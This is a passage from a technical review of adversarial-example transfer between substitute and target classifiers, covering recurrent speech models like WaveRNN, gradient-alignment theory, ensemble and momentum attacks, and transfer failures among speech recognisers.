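Gong and Poellabauer don't report a direct attack on WaveRNN. Without one, we can't tell from the error rates whether the substitute helped, because FGSM on WaveRNN's own gradient might have raised the error just as much.

They also report no classifier error for the clips with white noise, although they made such clips for the listeners. This matters a great deal on the emotion task, because a model so confused by noise that it called every clip "sad" would be wrong about half the time, roughly as often as WaveRNN was under attack. The speaker task is slightly more informative, since a model that always named the same person would be wrong about 75% of the time, and WaveRNN's error reached 62%. Random noise is usually a weak attack on image classifiers, but WaveRNN might be more sensitive to it.

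WaveRNN's error stayed flat at low perturbation strengths and then climbed rapidly past a certain level, while WaveCNN's error rose steadily. On the gender task, WaveRNN's error fluctuated, which Gong and Poellabauer attributed to the loss happening to reach a poor solution. The rapid rise could mean that WaveRNN tolerates noise up to some level and then breaks down. It could also mean that the perturbation pointed only partly in a direction that harms WaveRNN, so it had to be larger to have any effect. Testing WaveRNN on white noise at the same strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

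The attack hurt the target more than the substitute, which is surprising because an attack usually does the most damage to the model whose gradient it follows. On the emotion task the gap was 5.5 percentage points, which could be chance with about 437 test clips. The gaps of 6 points on gender and 18 on speaker are too large to be chance.

One possible reason is that the attack on WaveCNN was weak. Gong and Poellabauer describe all the classifiers as close to random guessing even at a strength of 0.08. With two labels, random guessing is still right about half the time, whereas a perfect attack would make the classifier always wrong. Two steps may have been too few, or WaveCNN's gradient may have been a poor predictor of the effect of changes this large. A gradient can be far from zero everywhere and still predict such effects poorly, so WaveCNN's plot doesn't by itself prove that its gradients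 are usable.

Gong and Poellabauer suggest that the attack transfers partly because the first sixteen layers of both models have the same design. They trained the models separately but on the same clips, so these layers probably learned similar filters. If so, the perturbation may work mainly by distorting the summary of each frame before it reaches the LSTM. The extra convolutional layers that replace the recurrence in WaveCNN might then contribute very little. An attacker could test this by changing WaveRNN's own frame summaries as much as possible, which requires no gradient through the LSTM.

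### Does the recurrent model use the early audio?

The substitute, WaveCNN, is meant to supply the early-audio gradient that WaveRNN lacks. This does not help if WaveRNN's output does not depend on early audio. If it does, an attack using the substitute might find a damaging change that one using the direct gradient would not, but only if WaveCNN responds to early sounds in a similar way.

WaveRNN's accuracy doesn't show which case applies. A speaker's gender and identity stay the same throughout a clip, and emotion usually does too, so a model could match WaveCNN's accuracy using only the last two seconds.

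The zero padding complicates this. The average utterance lasts 4.46 seconds, and Gong and Poellabauer padded short clips with zeros but don't say at which end. If the zeros came after the speech, the last 36,000 samples of an average clip would contain 0.7 seconds of speech followed by 1.5 seconds of padding, and WaveRNN would probably have needed information from earlier speech to reach 84% on emotion. If the zeros came first, the last 36,000 samples would be all speech, and WaveRNN could have reached 84% without using anything earlier.

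Both cases occur in LSTMs. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes an experiment with artificial sequences of 100 steps, each random noise except for one block that revealed the label. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary LSTM and how well its gradient matched the informative block, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The comparison model gives each step direct access to earlier inputs, so the gradient has a short path.

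| Informative steps | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Comparison model accuracy | Comparison model overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Middle 40 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Last 30 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The LSTM did little better than guessing when the informative block came first, so it evidently never learned to use the block. With the block in the middle, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used the block, yet its gradient had no measurable overlap with the block. The overlap scores are low even for the comparison model, so their exact values don't mean much, but the middle row shows that a trained LSTM, like the latched neuron, can depend on an input whose gradient is close to zero.

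A second experiment tested whether another model's gradient can identify important features that the LSTM's own gradient misses. The models had to identify which task people had performed from brain scans taken during the task and a rest period after it. The rest period held no useful information, but over 70% of the features that the LSTM's gradient ranked highest came from it. Removing the top 10% of features ranked by the LSTM's gradient lowered its accuracy by 2%, while removing the features chosen by the comparison model's gradient lowered it by 6%.

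This is the best evidence that a substitute's gradient can reveal weaknesses that a recurrent model's own gradient does not. But removing a feature is a much larger change than an adversarial attack's perturbation budget normally allows, and the comparison model was an LSTM with an added mechanism, not a convolutional network.

### Transferring only part of the perturbation

A simple experiment could show whether WaveCNN's early gradients help. The researcher would craft a perturbation on WaveCNN as before, then add only its early part to the clip, only its late part, or both. The natural split is at sample 60,000, but at least one version should use parts of equal length, because a longer part would have an advantage. The clips should contain speech for the full six seconds, so that padding doesn't affect the result.

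The researcher would also attack the early part directly with WaveRNN's own gradient and add random noise of the same size for comparison. Together these give four possible outcomes for the early part:

| Perturbation crafted on WaveCNN | Direct attack on WaveRNN | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No better than noise | No better than noise | WaveRNN ignores early audio, or both attacks are poor |
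| Better than noise | No better than noise | The substitute restored a usable gradient |
| Better than noise | Better than noise | WaveRNN's gradient was small but usable |
| No better than noise | Better than noise | The two models use early audio differently |

Only the second outcome would confirm the case for the substitute. Attacking the late part shows how much of the total damage the early part could account for. The researcher should record how far the correct label's lead falls, not just whether the label changes, because attacking either part alone might shrink the lead without reversing it. A direct attack that replaces the step Jacobians with the identity in the backward pass would also be useful, since it avoids the vanishing gradient without a second model.

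Nobody appears to have published this experiment. In the closest work, *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) attacked models that identify actions in video, such as a bench press. In these models, a convolutional network processes each of 40 frames, and a recurrent layer combines the results over time. They used the recurrent model's own gradient but perturbed only the beginning of the video.

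Changing only the first eight frames fooled the model on every video. Changing the first four worked on 91.8%, and changing only the first worked on 59.7%, although with fewer frames, each had to be changed more. A direct attack can therefore change a recurrent model's answer by altering only the early part of a sequence. In one example, though, the effect faded with time, and the last four frames went back to their correct label.

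Wei and colleagues also tested transfer from a non-recurrent model that averaged the frames' features. They computed perturbations for the first 20 frames and left the last 20 unchanged.

| Target | Direct attack | Crafted on the averaging model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 95.2% | 84.1% |
| LSTM | 100% | 96.8% |
| GRU | 100% | 95.2% |
| Averaging model | 87.3% | (same attack) |

The substitute worked well, but the direct attack was better on all three recurrent targets. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 60 to 70 videos, in which case the difference for the LSTM is about two videos.

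As with WaveCNN, perturbations crafted on the averaging model fooled the LSTM more often than they fooled the averaging model. Wei and colleagues explain that a recurrent layer carries the disturbance forward into the unchanged frames, which an averaging model can't do because it has no memory. This explains less in the speech experiment, because the perturbation there covered the whole clip.

The video models are also an easier case than WaveRNN. They label every frame as well as the whole video, so an early frame probably has a short path to the loss, and 40 frames are far fewer than 150. Wei and colleagues didn't test perturbations restricted to the late frames, so their results don't show whether early or late changes are more effective.

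Essay-scoring models provide some weaker evidence. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) altered essays at the start, in the middle or at the end, and the position had little effect on how much the scores changed. The alterations didn't use gradients, and the LSTM it tested used mean pooling, so the result may not hold for a model like WaveRNN.

We can't answer the question with an attack that chooses its own positions either. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked an LSTM that predicts from hospital records whether a patient will die. They wanted to change as few entries as possible, so their algorithm cancels any change below a threshold after every gradient step. They expected that changing a distant entry might work less well than changing a recent one. But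 an entry with a tiny gradient may never pass the threshold, whether the model has not retained it or the gradient understates its importance.

### A later attack on raw audio

In *STAA-Net*, Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024) make the comparison between direct and transferred attacks that Gong and Poellabauer left out, though on different models. One of their targets, Emo18, processes raw audio with three convolutional layers and a two-layer LSTM. They attacked it directly with PGD, and also with examples crafted on wav2vec 2.0, a large pretrained speech model that combines convolutional layers with a transformer. They used 8.7-second clips from IEMOCAP and six-second clips from DEMoS, an Italian emotional speech dataset.

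Chang and colleagues limited how many samples PGD could change, and the number varied between attacks. The table gives each attack's success rate against Emo18, followed by the average share of samples it changed in successful examples.

| Clips | Direct attack on Emo18 | Crafted on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, validation | 47.1% (36.0% changed) | 17.8% (8.3% changed) |
| IEMOCAP, test | 80.3% (29.2% changed) | 54.4% (15.9% changed) |
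| DEMoS, validation | 77.9% (14.6% changed) | 79.9% (22.3% changed) |
| DEMoS, test | 67.8% (9.9% changed) | 74.2% (23.1% changed) |

The direct attack can work against an LSTM that processes long stretches of raw audio. It fooled Emo18 on about two thirds of the DEMoS test clips. These clips have the same number of samples as those in WaveRNN's experiments, but the number of recurrent steps may differ because it depends on how much the convolutional layers shorten the audio.

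The comparison doesn't show whether the substitute or the direct attack is better. The direct attack was more successful on IEMOCAP and the substitute was more successful on DEMoS, but in all four cases the more successful attack also changed more samples. A fair test would let both attacks change the same number of samples.

These experiments do give a rough check on the effect of noise. Chang and colleagues also tested another attack, SparseFool, which changed 98% of the samples in DEMoS test clips when crafted on Emo18. Its perturbation peaked at about the same loudness as the direct PGD attack's, but it fooled Emo18 on only 13.4% of the clips. PGD's success therefore can't come from peak loudness alone. SparseFool may have changed most samples by very little, though, so this comparison can't replace a test with random noise.

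Chang and colleagues' main contribution is a generator, a network that produces a perturbation in a single pass, taking about a hundredth of a second. It fooled Emo18 on 78.5% of DEMoS test clips when trained against Emo18 itself and on 78.1% when trained against wav2vec 2.0, though the wav2vec-trained version changed about twice as many samples.

A generator may also get around the vanishing gradient because it applies the same filters throughout the clip. It could learn a harmful pattern from the late audio, where the LSTM's gradient is strong, and apply it to the early audio too. Chang and colleagues didn't test this.

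### Distilled students as gradient sources

WaveCNN was trained on the correct labels, not on WaveRNN's outputs. An attacker can instead use distillation, which trains a substitute (the student) to imitate the target (the teacher).

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, used distilled students to attack classifiers for sensor readings, heart recordings and similar data. One teacher labels each series by finding the most similar training example, after stretching the two series in time to align them. This method, called 1-NN DTW, has no gradient at all. The other teacher was a convolutional network. For both teachers, the student was a small convolutional network trained with the loss

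$$L = \gamma\, H\big(\sigma(z_f/\tau),\, \sigma(z_s/\tau)\big) + (1-\gamma)\, H\big(y,\, \sigma(z_s)\big).$$

Here $z_f$ and $z_s$ are the logits of the teacher and the student, $\sigma$ is the softmax function, $H$ is the cross-entropy and $y$ is the correct label. The temperature $\tau$, set to 10, makes the probabilities less extreme, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the wrong labels. When Karim and colleagues had access to the teacher's probabilities, they gave the two terms equal weight. In the black-box attack, they trained the student only on the teacher's predicted labels. They then trained a generator that takes a series and the student's input gradient and produces an altered series.

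The attack produced adversarial examples for all 42 datasets tested, although for some datasets this depended on the target label. With full access to the convolutional teacher, attacking it directly produced significantly more adversarial examples than the black-box attack through a student. On the Trace dataset, with one choice of target label, the direct attack found 37 adversarial examples, compared with one for the black-box attack.

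Despite this, a student could still work against a recurrent model. The convolutional teacher has a good gradient of its own, which a student can only approximate, while 1-NN DTW has no gradient to compare with. A recurrent teacher falls between these two cases because its gradient may be poor for part of the input. Karim and colleagues didn't test one. *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020) extended the method to 18 datasets that record several measurements at once, again with 1-NN DTW and a convolutional network as teachers.

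Distillation may have an advantage over training on the correct labels. If the recurrent model ignores early audio, a student that imitates it closely should also learn to ignore it, and the attack would then concentrate on the later audio that the recurrent model uses. But ordinary clips may not teach the student this. When early and late audio both reveal the speaker's gender, a student that relies on the beginning can give the same answers as a teacher that uses only the end.

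An attacker could fix this by joining the beginning of one clip to the end of a clip with a different label, then using the recurrent model to label the result. Training on these clips would help the substitute learn which part the recurrent model relies on. Even then, the substitute would learn to match the recurrent model's outputs, not how they respond to tiny changes in the input, so its gradient could still point in a different direction.

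*GENADA* (2026) distils the attack itself. It first runs an iterative version of FGSM on the target and stores the perturbations, then trains a generator to reproduce them. Each new attack then takes one pass through the generator and needs no further gradients from the target. The generator's output goes through a smooth tanh function rather than a sign function, because several steps of FGSM can change a sample by any amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, while a sign function could give only the two extremes.

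This approach saves time and removes the need for continued access to the target, but it doesn't correct a poor gradient. If the original attack on a recurrent model leaves the early part of a sequence unchanged or alters it arbitrarily, the generator can learn only from those perturbations.

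## What decides whether an adversarial example transfers?

An adversarial example is most likely to transfer when the target is sensitive to small changes in its input and the substitute's gradient points in a similar direction to the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived a formula relating transfer to these two factors in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. For a recurrent target, the formula implies that a substitute can match a direct attack under a max-norm budget but does worse under an L2 budget. It never predicts that the substitute will do better, so any advantage must come from effects it leaves out.

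### The target's gradient and the angle between the models

Let $g$ be the target's input gradient and $\hat g$ the substitute's, both at the original input. If the target's loss is roughly linear within the budget, a perturbation $\delta$ raises it by $g^\top\delta$. An attacker with an L2 budget who has only the substitute chooses $\delta = \varepsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. The target's loss then rises by

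$$\Delta L = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would follow $g$ itself and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, so $\cos\varphi$ is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

The size of the substitute's gradient cancels out in this formula. WaveCNN's gradient was clearly above zero over the whole clip, but that helps the attack only if the gradient also points in a direction that harms WaveRNN.

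Demontis and colleagues use three quantities to predict transfer:

- The size of the target's gradient, $\|g\|$. For a max-norm budget, this is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
- Gradient alignment, $\cos\varphi$.
- The variability of the substitute's loss surface. This is the variance of the substitute's loss at a given input when the attacker retrains it on different samples of the same kind of data.

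The formula describes a single step and doesn't include variability. Variability matters when an attack takes many steps, because those steps climb towards a peak in the substitute's loss. If that peak moves whenever the training data changes, the target probably doesn't have one in the same place.

### Tests on digits, malware and large image models

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the target and a different 5,900 for the substitute. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type. Regularisation penalises complexity during training, which tends to give a smoother function.

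Within each type, the strongly regularised model had smaller input gradients and was harder to fool. It was also the better substitute on average, and its loss varied less between training sets. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. Better-aligned pairs of models had a higher ratio of transferred to white-box error, as the formula predicts. Tests on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app, gave mostly the same results.

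Gradient size is a useful guide to how easily a model can be fooled only when comparing models of the same type. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest model to fool. So a smaller gradient doesn't show that a recurrent network is safer than a convolutional one, and none of the models in these tests was recurrent.

Large image classifiers are a harder test for the formula. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* measured the gradients of five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04. The formula implies that a transferred attack would need 25 to 100 times the budget of a direct attack to raise the loss by the same amount.

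Very small perturbations mostly failed to transfer. Changes averaging 1.2 to 1.6 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 fooled the network they were made for on every image, but other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. When the average change was about 23, other networks classified 5% to 39% correctly. Random noise of that size left 67% to 86% of the images correctly classified, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

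Adversarial examples can therefore transfer even with cosines this low if the perturbation is large. But a linear approximation is unlikely to hold over such a distance. In a plot for one image, the boundaries around the correct label lined up well across all five networks, even though their gradients at the image were almost perpendicular. Gradient alignment at the starting point may not reflect this kind of similarity.

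### A target that responds only to the end of a sequence

Consider a recurrent target whose gradient has the same size $a$ at each of the last $k$ of $n$ steps and is zero before that. The substitute's gradient has size $b$ at all $n$ steps and the same sign as the target's wherever the two overlap. Treat each step as a single number. Then

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{k\,ab}{\sqrt{k}\,a\cdot\sqrt{n}\,b} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

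If the target model has a gradient at only the last 50 of 150 steps, a transferred attack with an L2 budget keeps 58% of the white-box effect, because it uses two thirds of its squared budget on the first 100 steps, where the target doesn't respond.

Under a max-norm budget, a transferred example raises the target's loss as much as a white-box attack would. FGSM shifts each of the last $k$ entries by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon k a$. It also shifts the early entries, but this doesn't reduce how far the later ones can shift, because each entry has its own limit.

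In Gong and Poellabauer's plot, WaveRNN's gradient was visible over 36,000 of 96,000 samples, which would give a share of 0.61 under an L2 budget. But they used FGSM, so they would have lost nothing in this idealised case.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The target's loss is close to linear within the budget.
- The early gradient is exactly zero, and the early input really has no effect.
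- The non-zero entries of each gradient are equal in size. This matters only for the L2 result.
- The signs agree at every one of the last $k$ steps.

The last assumption is probably the least realistic. If the signs agree at only a fraction $p$ of those steps, both shares are multiplied by $2p-1$. When three quarters of the signs agree, the transferred attack keeps 0.29 of the white-box effect under the L2 budget and 0.5 under the max-norm budget.

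A similar waste occurs in image attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that if a substitute is sensitive to too many pixels, the perturbation may rely on pixels that the target smooths out or ignores.

In this account, a substitute can at best equal the direct attack, because a cosine can't exceed 1. To do better, it has to find a change whose effect the target's own gradient doesn't predict. For example, the latched neuron's derivative with respect to the first input was almost zero, but a large enough change to that input reversed the output.

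### Training a substitute by querying the target

Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute $F$ on labels from the target, starting with a small set of inputs $S_0$. In each round they enlarged the set by this rule:

$$S_{r+1} = S_r \cup \big\{x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{o(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_r\big\}.$$

Here $r$ counts the rounds, $o(x)$ is the label the target gave to $x$, $F_{o(x)}$ is the substitute's output for that label, and $\lambda$ is how much each pixel changes. When Papernot and colleagues chose the new points with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

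The substitute's training set doubles in every round, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. In one attack on the MetaMind network, the researchers drew the first 100 digits on a laptop trackpad. The finished substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but the MetaMind network misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples crafted using the substitute. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is a generous limit.

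*Transferability in Machine Learning* reduced the number of queries by extending only a random selection of points in later rounds. It also showed that a much simpler substitute, logistic regression, could work. With 800 queries, examples made with this substitute fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94%.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's architecture has a limited impact. They tested nine substitutes against a convolutional digit classifier. The substitute with the target's architecture had a transfer rate of 75.74%. Five other designs with convolutional layers ranged from 61% to 66%, and three without any ranged from 43% to 54%. The conclusion is fair for variations on a convolutional network, but removing the convolutions made a real difference. The experiment didn't measure how well a convolutional network would stand in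 for a recurrent one.

They also compared the signs of the substitute's and target's gradients. The signs agreed far more often than expected by chance, especially near the centre of the image, where the digit is. Adversarial examples made on substitutes with less agreement transferred less well.

In their tests of defences, attacks using a substitute sometimes beat direct attacks. FGSM failed on distilled networks when it used their own gradients, but succeeded when it used the gradients of a substitute trained on labels those networks had assigned. Transferred examples also did better against a network trained on weak adversarial examples of strength 0.15. At an attack strength of 0.3, they fooled it 38.54% of the time, compared with 10.12% for direct FGSM.

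Training the network on stronger examples, of strength 0.3, removed the substitute's advantage. At an attack strength of 0.4, the direct attack succeeded 29.56% of the time and the transferred one 10.30%. A substitute can therefore get around a misleading local gradient, but it doesn't help much against a network that resists larger changes. The direct attack took only one step, and a stronger one might have matched the substitute where the substitute did better.

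### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

An untargeted example only has to leave the region where the target model gives the correct label, while a targeted example has to land in the region of one particular wrong label. The locations of these wrong-label regions vary much more between models.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found that targeted examples crafted on one network produced the chosen label on another only 0% to 4% of the time. Larger perturbations didn't help. When an untargeted perturbation crafted on one of the networks fooled two networks, the two gave the same wrong label only 13% to 35% of the time.

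The study also mapped the labels that the networks assigned to points around one image, on a plane spanned by one network's gradient and a random direction. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels on this plane. A single step along the gradient therefore has little chance of reaching a label that the attacker picked in advance, even on the substitute. Farther from the image, the networks' maps differed from one another.

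Crafting adversarial examples on four networks at once raised their success rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%. The three highest rates were for ResNets, each of which had the other two ResNets among its four substitutes. Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model the researchers did not know, gave 18% of the examples crafted on four networks a label close to the one the researchers had chosen, compared with 2% of those crafted on a single network.

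### Why transfer can work better in one direction

The cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the target, but the formula multiplies it by the size of the target's gradient. If model B is more sensitive than model A, examples crafted on A will do more damage to B than examples crafted on B will do to A. This may partly explain why WaveCNN's examples hurt WaveRNN more than they hurt WaveCNN itself.

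Among the ImageNet networks, adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-152 reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 11%, while those crafted on GoogLeNet reduced ResNet-152's to 39%. GoogLeNet was also more sensitive to random noise, so it may be easier to fool. But ResNet-152 may also be a better substitute, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

The differences can be much larger between unrelated kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of adversarial digits, depending on which model they came from, while a neural network misclassified between 0.8% and 38%. But the perturbations crafted on the decision tree were about a tenth as large as most of the others, which partly explains why few of them transferred.

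A decision tree has no useful gradient, so the formula can't explain its weakness. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the label. Gradient attacks under an L2 budget alter almost every pixel, so they often cross such a threshold by accident. In the malware test, where the attacker could change only a few features, collections of trees were much harder to fool.

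### Overfitting to the substitute

A stronger attack on the substitute can transfer less well. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared many attacks under the same conditions. They crafted adversarial examples from 1,000 images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a max-norm budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table shows how often three networks misclassified these examples. VGG-16 is also convolutional, and ViT is a transformer.

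| Attack | ResNet-50, the substitute | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Iterative FGSM was twice as successful as one-step FGSM on the substitute, ResNet-50, but less successful on both targets. Each step fits the perturbation more closely to details of the substitute's loss surface that the target doesn't share. When attacks use a model's own gradient, a one-step attack that beats an iterative one is normally a warning sign of gradient masking. That sign is absent here, because the iterative attack did better on ResNet-50.

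Momentum reduces overfitting by adding up gradients from successive rounds:

$$m^{(k+1)} = \mu\, m^{(k)} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\|_1}.$$

The attack then steps along the sign of $m^{(k+1)}$. The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Directions that recur across steps accumulate, while those specific to a single point tend to cancel. Variance tuning also uses the gradients at random points near the current input, which smooths small irregularities in the loss.

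Wang and colleagues found that three of the more elaborate attacks they tested had lower average success rates than plain momentum. They conclude that some earlier papers may not have compared attacks fairly.

An adversarial example is also more likely to transfer if the attacker keeps perturbing the input after the substitute's label has changed. The smallest perturbation that changes the label leaves the input just past the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may lie slightly farther away. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the whole perturbation budget to make the substitute as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

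### Several substitutes, or a smoother one

An ensemble attack builds one perturbation against several substitutes at once, typically by averaging their outputs. An example that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of any one. Suppose four substitutes and the target all have gradients of equal length, with a cosine of 0.02 between every pair. The average of the four substitute gradients then has a cosine of about 0.04 with the target's gradient, so by the formula the effect is roughly double that of a single substitute.

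Attacks that craft examples on several substitutes at once have reported high success rates. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, untargeted examples crafted on four networks reduced the fifth's accuracy to at most 6%, with smaller perturbations than in the single-substitute attacks. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used four undefended substitutes and reported an average success rate of 82% against eight defended models. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) combined an ensemble with a form of momentum and reported an average above 98.6%, but that average overstates transfer because it includes the four networks used to craft the examples.

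An attacker can also use a smoother substitute, obtained through regularisation or adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples and tends to make its loss smoother around each input. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested adversarial training on 2,000 ImageNet images and found that perturbations crafted on adversarially trained models transferred better than those from standard ones. Adversarially trained targets resisted examples from standard substitutes but were surprisingly vulnerable to those from other adversarially trained models.

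A more robust substitute isn't necessarily a better one, though. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. It then took substitutes from different parts of the ranking and used nine attacks to transfer examples to the other defended models. The substitute's robustness had no significant effect on transfer. This is compatible with the finding in *Defense That Attacks*, which compared defended models with standard ones, because this experiment compared defended models only with each other. Adversarially training a substitute may therefore improve transfer even if choosing the most robust of several defended models doesn't.

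Many of these success rates also depend on lenient tests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes untargeted transfer with a max-norm budget of 16/255 as the common protocol, and adds stricter tests because large distortions and easy objectives can make transfer look better than it is. Wang and colleagues used the same budget, so their ranking of methods is more informative than their absolute rates, though the ranking comes entirely from image classifiers.

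## When do attacks transfer between speech recognisers?

Untargeted attacks often transfer between speech recognisers, especially when the target is a fine-tuned copy of the substitute. Targeted attacks rarely transfer unless both models were pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. Recurrence seems to make targeted transfer harder, but the main evidence is one experiment on very small models.

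In *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) reported the most complete failure of transfer. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, the LSTM recogniser that Carlini and Wagner had attacked directly with complete success. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights. Abdullah and colleagues picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 17,243 adversarial examples for eleven target phrases, such as "open the door". No example made another copy output the target phrase, or even include it among its ten most likely transcriptions. None of the 239,968 examples made with PGD transferred either. Transfer also failed between copies trained with the same seed.

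They attribute the failed transfer to small random variations in how graphics processors carry out the training, which cause identical training runs to produce different models. This explains why the copies differ, but not why such differences stop the attack from transferring. In a later test by the same group, targeted examples transferred every time between small image classifiers that also came from identical training runs.

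Attacks transferred much more often when they aimed for a transcription that the substitute already ranked highly. For the second-ranked transcription, quiet examples transferred 6.5% of the time and louder, higher-confidence ones 40%. For the third-ranked, the rates were 3% and 31%. Targeted transfer between these recognisers is therefore possible if the chosen phrase is close to what the speaker said.

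### Changing one part of a recogniser at a time

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which parts of a recogniser prevent transfer. They started with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They then built a much simpler recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, that identifies the spoken digits one to nine in one-second recordings. It converts each frame of sound into MFCCs, passes these through a network with a simple recurrent layer, and outputs a character for each frame. A final step merges the characters into a word.

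They trained five copies of this recogniser with identical settings. For each copy, they used an attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's to search for perturbations that would make it output a chosen digit. They ran the attack for 500 iterations, saved the result every 50, and made sure that copy's confidence in the chosen digit was above 0.99. This produced 4,050 adversarial examples, and they tested each one on the other four copies. They then changed one part of the recogniser, trained five new copies and repeated the attack.

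| Version of the recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Trainable layers in place of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |
| Images of digits instead of speech | 19% |

Changing the type of output increased transfer the most. In the original recogniser, the attacker has to produce a suitable character at every frame, and a few wrong frames can turn "cat" into "hat". When the recogniser instead gave one label for the whole recording, almost every example transferred. That version still had its recurrent layer, so recurrence alone doesn't prevent targeted transfer.

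Replacing the recurrent layer with a convolutional one of about the same size doubled the transfer rate, but Abdullah and colleagues don't establish why. A recurrent layer may carry small differences between two copies of the model from frame to frame, so more characters come out wrong. A vanishing gradient is a less likely cause, because the loss covers every frame and the attack reached high confidence on the substitute. Abdullah and colleagues expect LSTMs and GRUs to reduce transfer further because these have more parameters, but they didn't test either.

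MFCCs discard some of the fine detail in a sound. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that this acts as regularisation and makes the target harder to fool. Without MFCCs, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 iterations to 57% after 500. They attribute this fall to longer attacks overfitting the substitute. With MFCCs, the number of iterations made little difference.

A larger vocabulary increases the range of wrong words an attack could produce. It also reduced the copies' agreement on unaltered recordings from 92% to 87%, but Abdullah and colleagues argue that this drop is too small to explain the fall in transfer from 42% to 19%.

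Longer sequences reduced transfer the most, but individual words may have been no harder to control. If each of the four digits transferred independently with a 42% chance, all four would succeed $0.42^4$, or about 3%, of the time, close to the measured rate of 4%. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two successes in a million attempts.

For the last row of the table, Abdullah and colleagues unrolled each image into a single sequence of 16,384 values and fed it to the speech recogniser. This places vertically neighbouring pixels far apart, and MFCCs weren't designed for such data. The result doesn't mean that images generally transfer worse than speech, because the image classifiers that gave 100% were convolutional networks of about the same size.

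The substitute and the target always had the same design, so the 88% is the transfer rate from one convolutional recogniser to another. We can't use it to predict how well an attack like the one from WaveCNN to WaveRNN would work. The attack also penalised large perturbations but didn't cap their size, and a strict cap might have lowered all the rates.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to full-size recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues trained several large recognisers on about 1,000 hours of speech, using wav2letter, a convolutional design without recurrence. No targeted example transferred between them. At a success rate of 88% per word, again assuming independence, about 15% of attacks on a 15-word sentence would still succeed. The larger vocabulary and model size probably account for at least part of the difference.

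### Perturbations that fit only one model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues had offered another explanation for the failures on DeepSpeech a year before the ablation. In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), they argued that the perturbations had overfitted to the substitute and contained only weak traces of the target phrase. If so, a more robust perturbation should transfer.

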